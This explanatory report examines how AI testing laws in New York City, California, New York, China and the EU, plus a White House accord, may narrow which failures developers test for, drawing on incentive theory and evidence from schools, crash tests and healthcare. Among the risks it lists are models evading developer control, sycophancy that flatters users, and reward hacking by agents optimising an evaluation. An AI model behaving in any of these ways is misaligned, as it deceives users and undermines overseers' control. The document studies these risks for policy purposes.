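# How Legally Required AI Tests Shape Which Failures Developers Look For

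## What do AI laws require developers to test for?

AI developers test whether a model answers accurately, whether it treats groups of people differently, and whether it would help someone build a weapon, among other things. For most of the field's history, developers chose what to test. Since the early 2020s, governments in the United States, Europe and China have begun to require some tests by law. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, China requires checks for forbidden content, and California requires the largest developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. Each law covers only some possible failures, so required tests could draw developers' attention away from failures that no law covers.

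An *evaluation* is a test or structured examination of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It measures a *property*, such as racial bias, toxicity or the ability to help with cyberattacks. A system's *propensity* is what it tends to do, which can differ a lot from what it is able to do. For example, a model may be able to write malicious software but almost always refuse. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes the two most common types of evaluation, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark scores a model on a standard dataset with a fixed metric. In red-teaming, a group of testers acts as an adversary and tries to make the system fail.

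An *evaluation mandate* is a legal duty to evaluate a system. Without one, testing depends on choice or contract, and contracts sometimes forbid it. Ho and colleagues report that a prominent law school nearly signed a licence that would have barred it from any "test or review" of a generative AI product.

Testing mandates differ mainly in how much they leave to the people who carry them out. A law can specify a metric and how to calculate it. It can name a risk and let the developer decide how to measure it. Or it can set an *open-ended duty*, which requires the developer to identify risks the system poses beyond any the law lists. Laws often combine these approaches.

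### Laws that name the metric

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. It makes the employer or agency using the tool responsible for meeting this requirement and places no duty on the company that built it.

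The city's rules require the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its candidates whom the tool moves forward, and divide it by the highest group's rate. The result is the *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the median. The auditor repeats this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two.

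Local Law 144 does not set a failing ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb that a ratio below four fifths suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not adopt it. This law lets an employer with a ratio of 0.75 keep using the tool once it has published a summary of the audit and notified candidates. The calculation does not cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job.

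China's rules for generative AI are more prescriptive still, because they add a pass mark. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers of public services that could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Since 1 November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has specified what the assessment should look for. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations, and says at least 90% of a sample of answers should be acceptable. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers have good reason to follow it because the officials who handle the filings judge them against it.

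### Laws that name the risk

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

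The law is about "catastrophic risk", and its definition is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model must materially contribute in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
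- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers decide how to test for these risks. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and their results and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the statute sets no minimum for their involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer may change its framework, including the thresholds, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

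The words "single incident" seem to exclude harm that builds up across many smaller incidents. For example, a chatbot prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, could slowly worsen the delusions of thousands of people. The total harm could be large, but no one incident would reach the threshold. The law provides for an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, of which models and developers count as "frontier" or "large", but the review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

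New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act into line with California's SB 53.

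Pozza, Scott and White note that the framework requirement uses California's language. Its opening differs slightly. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. Developers still define their own capability thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) points out that the final act omits the third-party audit requirement found in earlier drafts and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California generally allows 15 days.

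New York may eventually stand apart because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act and could conceivably be more specific about assessments than the legislature was. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the department had opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general had set up an enforcement unit. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with two other state laws.

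These statutes cover a small part of what state legislators worry about with AI. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the RAISE Act focuses on catastrophic harm, while most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

### The open-ended duty

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to search for failures. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarizes the article's four duties: evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate such risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article does not list the risks to test for, and CSET found it unclear what the duty to assess "possible systemic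 risks" means in practice.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission released in July 2025, lists four *specified risks* that a developer must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, the developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights by examining the model's capabilities, its propensities and the conditions of its use, such as how much human oversight it has. The developer must then write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, and test for each. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the evaluations should include "open-ended testing for emerging properties". No other regime described here has a comparable instruction.

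Developers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, in measurable tiers, and must do so in advance so that they can't relax them as a release date approaches. Their reports go to the EU's AI Office. The public gets summaries only under limited conditions, a restriction that CSET regretted.

Article 55 is binding, but signing the Code is voluntary. Regulators treat adherence to the Code as a sign of compliance with the Act, and a company that declines to sign, as Meta said it would, has to show compliance some other way. The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models released before the rules applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

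The United States also has an open-ended duty, but it binds federal agencies rather than developers. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum that requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deployment and to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit and potential risks. These requirements affect vendors through their contracts.

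### Voluntary commitments

No federal law specifies what American frontier developers must test for. In 2023, seven leading companies promised to red-team their models for societal and national security risks, but Ho and colleagues observe that the document setting out these commitments never defined red-teaming. An executive order later that year directed the Commerce Department to require developers of high-risk models to share red-team results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

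The current promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and whether the model enters technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the controls work, and a board committee oversees the whole process.

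The Accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formal industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws.

In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a first board committee review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to monitoring alignment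 "around critical areas", but the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that those areas are not yet fully defined.

The federal government reviews frontier systems under a separate voluntary framework. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September 2026, when a coalition letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to release it.

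| Law or commitment (status, December 2026) | Named properties | Who picks the test | Pass mark | Who sees the result | Important properties not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (in force) | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity | The city fixes the calculation; an independent auditor runs it | None | The public, in summary | Bias by age or disability; whether the tool predicts job performance |
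| China's GB/T 45654-2025 (in effect; formally a recommendation) | 31 content risks | The standard sets the method; the provider builds the question bank | Yes, 90% of sampled answers acceptable | The regulator | Loss of control; sycophancy |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, evading control | The developer | Only thresholds the developer sets | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | Bias; sycophancy; harm spread over many small incidents |
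| New York RAISE Act (enacted; in force from 1 January 2027) | Catastrophic risk, much as in California | The developer | Only thresholds the developer sets | The public, in summary | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code (in force; the Code is voluntary) | Four specified risks, plus others the developer finds | The developer, to a state-of-the-art standard | Tiers the developer sets in advance | The AI Office; the public in limited cases | Bias and sycophancy are not specified risks, though the open-ended duty may reach them |
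| White House Accord (voluntary) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended access to systems | The company | None yet; internal standards due 31 January 2027 | The board committee | Bias; manipulation |

### Companies' own frameworks

Much of the testing these laws describe predates them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents committed the company to *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could enable severe harm, for example through weapons or cyberattacks. The companies chose which properties to test and what thresholds to set, and no government could penalize them for changing either. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice,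 but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

Testing was also uneven before any law required it. In July 2025, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

Under SB 53, a large developer still writes its own framework, but since January 2026 it breaks the law if it ignores that framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. The date of a test therefore matters when tracing the effects of mandates. A company that tested a model for help with biological weapons in 2024 was following its own policy, so SB 53 cannot explain that test or anything the company overlooked while running it.

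## Why might a required test reduce the search for other failures?

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem with an employer, the "principal", who wants several things from a worker, the "agent", but can measure only some of them. Basing pay on a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it and, if the tasks compete for the same hours, less into those the employer can't measure. One of the paper's examples is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Researchers have since looked for similar effects in schools and health care.

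In AI regulation, the developer is the agent, and the public, acting through a regulator, is the principal. The developer's reward is being allowed to sell a product or avoiding a fine.

Rewarding one task reduces effort on another when the two are substitutes, meaning that an extra hour on one makes the next hour on the other harder to fit in, as happens to anyone with a fixed working day. If work on one task doesn't make the other harder or easier, the reward leaves effort on the other unchanged. If it makes the other easier, the reward can increase effort on both.

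### A developer with 100 evaluator-days

Suppose a developer can test a model for racial bias and for sycophancy. It spends e1 days on bias and e2 days on sycophancy, and values the results at

w1√e1 + w2√e2

The weights w1 and w2 stand for how much the developer gains from finding each kind of failure, whether the gain comes from customers, reputation, conscience or the law. The square roots represent diminishing returns, because the first ten days of testing turn up more failures than the next ten.

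Suppose a developer has 100 days to split between testing for bias and testing for sycophancy, and e days on a property are worth w√e, where w is the weight the developer gives that property. The developer does best when one more day is worth the same on either property, so w1/(2√e1) = w2/(2√e2), or e1/e2 = (w1/w2)². Equal weights give 50 days each. If a law then requires the bias test and the penalty for neglecting it doubles w1, the ratio becomes 2² = 4, and the developer spends 80 days on bias and 20 on sycophancy.

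Sycophancy testing has dropped from 50 days to 20, a 60% cut, but its value, measured as the square root of days, has fallen only about 37%, from 7.1 to 4.5, because a sensible team cuts its least productive days first. Whether the change is bad depends on what the public wants. If bias matters twice as much as sycophancy and the developer had been undervaluing it, an 80/20 split in favor of bias testing is the best possible one, and the law has corrected a mistake. If the two matter equally, their combined value falls from 14.1 to 13.4, or about 5%.

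Many laws require a minimum amount of testing instead of offering a reward that grows with effort. A 40-day minimum for bias testing doesn't affect a developer that already spends 50 days on it. An 80-day minimum produces the same 80/20 split as before, but gives the developer no legal reason to spend an 81st day.

All of this assumes that the developer can't get more evaluators. Suppose it can buy as many evaluator days as it likes at a constant price p. It then keeps buying days for each property until the last one is worth p, which gives e = (w/2p)². At the price that originally led it to buy 50 days of each, doubling w1 raises e1 to 200 and leaves e2, the days spent testing for sycophancy, at 50. The developer pays for 250 days in total instead of 100.

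Real developers are probably somewhere in between. If the price of a day of testing rises in proportion to the total number of days bought, as it might when skilled evaluators are scarce, bias testing rises to about 109 days and sycophancy testing falls to about 27. A release date can also act as a fixed budget, even at a very rich company, because a team can fit in only so much testing before launch.

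A required test can also increase the search for other failures, because tests share staff and tools. A team that builds software to run thousands of simulated conversations for a required bias test can reuse it to look for sycophancy. If that cuts the price of a day of sycophancy testing by a fifth, and the developer can buy as many days as it wants, e2 rises from 50 to 50/0.8², or about 78. Testers may also find other failures by chance, such as flattery in transcripts they are checking for bias.

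In their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some useful work without a specific reward for it. This matters here because a required test can't reduce a developer's sycophancy testing if the developer never did any. Where unrewarded work is valuable, it may be best to offer no specific reward for measurable work either. In their example of a home-remodelling contract, attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure, while finishing on time is measurable, so the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality.

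In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), Holmstrom wrote that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by rewarding a poor measure of it or by weakening the reward for a task that is easier to measure. Applied to AI, this would sometimes mean weakening a testing requirement to encourage the search for other failures. Weakening it makes sense only if developers do worthwhile testing on their own and the required test isn't guarding against the failure people most need to avoid.

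### Targets that leave something out

A harsher result comes from research on AI systems themselves. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a machine that optimises a target that omits some of what its designer values. The designer cares about L attributes of the world, but the target, or proxy, includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so past some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

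They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target, so it would not have settled yet.

Hitting the minimum need not be a disaster, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first, compactness, means roughly that nobody can push the world indefinitely in any direction without reaching a state that is impossible or unacceptably bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold for a given level of utility, however low, optimising a fixed proxy eventually takes the designer's utility to that level or below, whatever route the machine takes.

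Neth finds in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. In one example, people value x and y equally, neither can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. A machine that maximizes only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they both start at 2, even though the example satisfies compactness. Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet a proxy can still do damage in that case.

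Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Under that condition, optimising the proxy for long enough leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance seems easier to apply to testing. It holds if developers currently do some unrequired testing whose complete loss would outweigh any improvement in the required tests.

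Even so, these results concern the long run and, in part, worst cases. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in a target, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. It adds that the proxy constructed in the proof is not natural, and that most natural proxies should be well aligned if they have to track the true goal closely.

A company under a testing law also optimises much less single-mindedly than the machine in these theorems, since it still has customers and a reputation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) offers a way to express this difference, although it models an AI agent's effort, not a developer's. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the agent. A measured property gets a weight of λr + (1−λ)w, where r is the evaluation's reward and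 w is the property's true worth. An unmeasured property gets only (1−λ)w.

The worked example fits this formula. With r and w at 1 and λ at 0.5, the weights are 1 for bias and 0.5 for sycophancy, which again gives an 80/20 split. At λ = 0.9 the split is about 99/1. At λ = 1 the developer stops testing for sycophancy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict. How far a mandate narrows a developer's search therefore depends heavily on how many other reasons the developer has to test.

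Wang and Huang note that correlation between properties reduces the neglect of unmeasured ones, because work on a measured property can also improve an unmeasured one. Some neglect remains unless the correlation is perfect.

Changing the target also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can guarantee improvement by repeatedly resetting the target to the attributes that currently matter most, provided the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates. Neth objects that someone must be able to measure every attribute at some point, and a proxy was used because they were hard to measure. California's annual review under SB 53 does not change the definition of catastrophic risk, so it is not this kind of update.

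### Pressures that don't need a fixed budget

In the constant-price case, a required test can reduce even a rich developer's other testing if it lowers w2, the value the developer puts on unrequired testing. If w2 halves, e2 falls from 50 days to 12.5, even though the developer could afford more. Several things could lower w2.

One possible reason is that a required test may encourage suppliers to sell narrower audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a product that their auditing company, Eticas, built for New York City's Local Law 144 by adapting its broader bias-auditing framework to the law's specific requirements. The product gives employers a convenient way to comply, so a broader audit becomes an optional extra that someone has to justify. This example shows a supplier building a product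 to fit a mandate. It doesn't show that any employer bought the narrower audit when it would otherwise have bought the broader one, and many customers may previously have bought no audit at all.

According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an audit against set criteria takes those criteria from the formal requirements of a law or standard, and overly restrictive requirements can turn the work into a checklist. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expected similar pressure in the audits of online platforms that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. They warned that ambitious research methods might not survive the "standardising grip" of traditional auditors, layers of subcontracting and tight timelines. They based this forecast on legal texts and the early industry, and did not measure what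 auditors later did.

A good result can also reassure people about things the test didn't measure. A board member who hears that a model "passed" may see less point in paying for more tests. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that a single score hides trade-offs between safety, fairness and other properties, which encourages overconfidence. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a buyer who takes "audited" to mean "fair" has misunderstood the result even for the one property the audit covers.

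Liability could also discourage tests that the law doesn't require. Suppose a developer voluntarily tests for sycophancy, finds that the model encourages delusions, and releases it anyway. If a user later sues, the internal report is evidence that the company knew, whereas a company that never ran the test would have no such report. This risk hardly matters for a required test, because skipping it is itself an offence. But liability also gives companies reasons to test, since a court may find that a careful company should have looked, and a company that finds a failure early can fix it before anyone gets hurt. This argument is based on incentives, and how much they affect AI testing in practice is an open question.

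Finally, a duty on one company can lead another to do less about safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the product's revenue. In their model, weak regulation of the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

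In the simplest version of the model, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split evenly between the developer and the specialist, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a law, each adds 1 unit, so the product reaches 2 and each company earns a profit of 3. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.8 units. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist will still supply all 1.8, because its revenue of 3.6 exceeds its cost of 3.24. The developer also receives 3.6 but pays nothing, so it does better by adding no safety, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

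Local Law 144 has a similar structure, since it binds the employer, not the company that built the tool. But the model represents safety as one quantity, so it can't predict which properties would go untested. Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable minimums for both companies can improve safety and performance together.

### Telling the explanations apart

If developers miss a failure that no law mentions, that is weak evidence against a mandate, because the miss has at least four possible explanations.

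*Displacement* means moving effort from an unrequired property to a required one, as in the shift from 50/50 to 80/20. *Stopping at the requirement* means testing what the law requires and nothing more, without having cut other tests. The law causes the resulting gap only if the developer would otherwise have tested more widely.

Other failures would have gone unnoticed regardless of the law. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent bias audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, that regulation also targets specified uses, and that the search for new kinds of harm receives too little attention. Researchers and legislators can both choose hiring because it matters, so this shared focus doesn't show that regulation caused the neglect.

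Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* gives another reason to expect neglect even without a mandate. Writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, before the American frontier laws took effect, Leicht argued that media attention and developers' marketing favoured dramatic findings about what a model could do over work on propensities, such as sycophancy, which was harder to turn into a headline. Growing complexity would also cause gaps. Wang and Huang assume that an agent's tools interact in pairs. If every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 properties to check and one with 20 has at least 210, an increase that few testing budgets match.

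The remaining possibility is that the developer already knew about the failure. Leicht complained that developers were increasingly releasing models with worrying evaluation results that had no tangible effect on the release. More searching would not have helped in those cases, because the problem was how the company responded to the results.

| Explanation | What happened to testing of the unrequired property | Records that would point to it |
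|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The developer cut it to make room for required tests | Evaluator-days by property before and after the law, compared with developers outside it |
| Stopping at the requirement | The developer cut nothing but added only what the law required | Test plans and rejected proposals, with the reasons for rejecting them |
| Missed anyway | It was absent or inadequate, and would have been without the law | The same gap before the law and at comparable developers outside it |
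| Known but tolerated | A test or complaint had already revealed the failure | Dated internal reports and the release decisions that followed |

Comparing developers covered by the law with similar uncovered ones helps estimate how much other testing a required test displaces. Suppose a covered developer cuts sycophancy testing from 50 days to 20 while an uncovered one goes from 50 to 40. The uncovered developer's cut suggests that 10 of the lost days reflect a general trend, so 20 days is a reasonable estimate of displacement. If the covered developer stays at 10 days while the uncovered one grows from 10 to 30, the covered developer has cut nothing, but the law may have kept it from adding 20 days. If both stay at 10, they would probably have missed the failure even without the law. Each estimate assumes that, without the law, both developers would have changed their testing by the same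 number of days.

Existing laws allow some of these comparisons. SB 53's heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold, and Local Law 144 applies in only one city. The comparisons are rough because few frontier developers fall on either side of SB 53's threshold, a company just below it may prepare early, and a vendor can sell the same narrow test to covered and uncovered customers.

The necessary records are also mostly private. The public summaries that SB 53 requires don't have to list other tests that a developer dropped or that its staff proposed but never ran.

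## What happened in other industries with required tests?

Researchers who study schools, nursing homes, doctors and car makers can often see both what a test measured and what it left out. In AI they mostly can't, because the records are private. The law requires only some of the tests in these industries. A US law required the school tests, and the US government published the nursing-home scores. British family doctors earned extra pay for meeting targets, and car makers face a private rating that no law requires them to pass.

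### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers, crash-tests new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced a small-overlap test, in which 25% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph, as when a front corner strikes a tree. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side because many cars carry only a driver.

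Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a real frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones.

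In 2016 IIHS engineers reported results from running the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two were marginal and the Toyota RAV4 was poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side, and the door opened. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

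Even without a test, the two sides would perform somewhat differently. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side, and results vary a little from crash to crash. IIHS thought this could explain the small gaps in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but performed unevenly, and IIHS suspected that their makers had used thicker or stronger material on the driver's side only.

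An older test gives stronger evidence that the choice of side was to blame. IIHS's moderate-overlap test uses 40% of the car's width, also on the driver's side. When engineers tried it on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did well enough to earn a good rating. Countries with right-hand-drive cars run that test on the opposite corner, so a company that sells worldwide has to protect both. By contrast, only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but one of them was the model with the worst small-overlap result, so its designers were clearly able to protect both sides when both were tested.

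Manufacturers seem to have stopped at what the test required. IIHS reported no passenger-side tests from before 2012, so its results can't show whether protection there got worse, and they don't suggest that manufacturers weakened one side to strengthen the other. A company that reinforces only the driver's side presumably knows it hasn't reinforced the passenger side, so the gap is partly a known and tolerated failure. IIHS tolerated it too, having encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner.

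### School time moved, but science scores held up

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and penalize schools that missed target pass rates. *Analysis Finds Time Stolen From Other Subjects for Math, Reading* (Manzo, 2008) reports a Center on Education Policy analysis, which found that most elementary schools added at least 75 minutes a week of reading and mathematics in the law's first five years. Many took the time from science, social studies, the arts, physical education and recess. ASCD's *The Impact of NCLB* describes a survey of 299 school districts in which 71% said their elementary schools had cut time in at least one other subject.

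These figures are officials' own accounts and have no comparison group. *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices* (Dee, Jacob and Schwartz, 2012) compared states where the Act introduced penalties for schools with poor test results with states that already had such penalties before 2002, where the Act changed less. It found that the Act moved teaching time from science and social studies to reading, while total time on the core subjects stayed the same.

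That is displacement within a fixed amount of teaching time, assuming the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar paths. The same study found that the Act raised spending by nearly $600 per pupil, but schools did not use the money to lengthen core teaching.

The extra reading time seems to have done little to improve reading. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) used a similar comparison and found gains in mathematics among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones, but no evidence of gains in reading.

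Pupils who lose science lessons don't necessarily learn less science, however. *Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, compares very similar schools that faced different risks of failing because their states set different rules. Greater pressure had neutral or positive effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their test scores in reading, mathematics and science. The test scores came from exams that carried no penalty for the school, so teachers had little reason to coach pupils for them.

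Schools may have cut their least productive science lessons first, just as the developer with 100 evaluator-days cut its least productive tests first. Better reading may also have helped pupils learn science. Teachers' total hours also rose a little, because untenured teachers in the tested grades worked longer than their peers. But the exams didn't cover history, art or music, so the study can't rule out losses in those subjects.

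### Paid and unpaid care in British surgeries

In April 2004 the UK began linking up to 25% of family doctors' income to quality targets, in a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. It started with 76 clinical indicators and 70 others. The designers made the list long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few activities.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, tested whether care that the scheme did not pay for suffered. They examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They started with 428 candidate indicators and kept 42 that they could measure consistently. The scheme paid for 23 of these. They projected each indicator's trend over the three years to March 2003 forward and compared it with what doctors did after the payments began.

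| Type of care | Difference from projection, first year of payments | Difference from projection, third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement, such as recording blood pressure in diabetes | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Unpaid measurement, such as recording blood sugar in hypertension | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Paid prescribing, such as flu vaccine in diabetes | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid prescribing, such as bone-protecting drugs in osteoporosis | −0.9 | −1.7 |

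In the first year, the differences for unpaid care were too small to distinguish from zero. By the third year, seven of the nine unpaid measurement indicators and four of the ten unpaid prescribing indicators were significantly below projection.

Doctors recorded blood sugar for more patients with hypertension every year, even though they weren't paid for this work. Practices had a record for 25% of these patients in 2000–01 and 78% in 2006–07. The 2006–07 figure counts as a shortfall because the earlier trend pointed to 91%.

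So the finding depends on whether the trend would have continued without the payments. Every practice joined at once, so there was no comparison group. In a reply to critics, Doran and colleagues agreed that a trial would have been better. But they checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and the errors were small.

Still, six of the 23 paid indicators had also fallen below projection by the third year. Some practices may have had little room left to improve. In the first year, most had also passed the level that earned the maximum payment, so doing better brought no more money. If improvement was slowing everywhere, displacement explains only part of the 5.6-point shortfall.

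Care that the scheme did not pay for also varied a great deal. Doctors recorded the weight of osteoarthritis patients 11.6 points more often than projected, and they avoided antibiotics for coughs and similar infections 8.2 points more often. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and found some evidence that the payments affected care they did not cover. For example, paying doctors to give smoking advice to one group of patients was associated with more advice to patients outside the group.

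The evidence of harm in the same review is limited. All its figures for care that the scheme never paid for come from Doran and colleagues' 19 indicators. Interview studies support these figures, with many surgery staff saying that the targets drew attention away from care that earned no payment and from patients' own concerns. But two decades after the scheme began, the best estimate of how much attention it drew away still comes from one study without a comparison group.

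### Two answers from American nursing homes

In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began publishing selected quality measures, such as the share of residents confined to bed, for every nursing home in six pilot states. It extended the policy nationwide that November. Inspectors already visited homes about once a year and checked roughly 190 standards, so researchers had an independent record of aspects of quality that the published measures left out.

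Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes' scores improved on the published dimensions of quality and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut resources for quality, which suggests that they shifted effort toward the published dimensions rather than saving money. They had a reason to do so because demand from families became sensitive to changes in the published measures.

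A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compared inspections of 5,434 homes before and after April 2002, in pilot states and in other states. Publication reduced the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, one of the published measures, by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6%. Meanwhile, inspectors issued 1.2 more citations per visit for failures to meet minimum standards.

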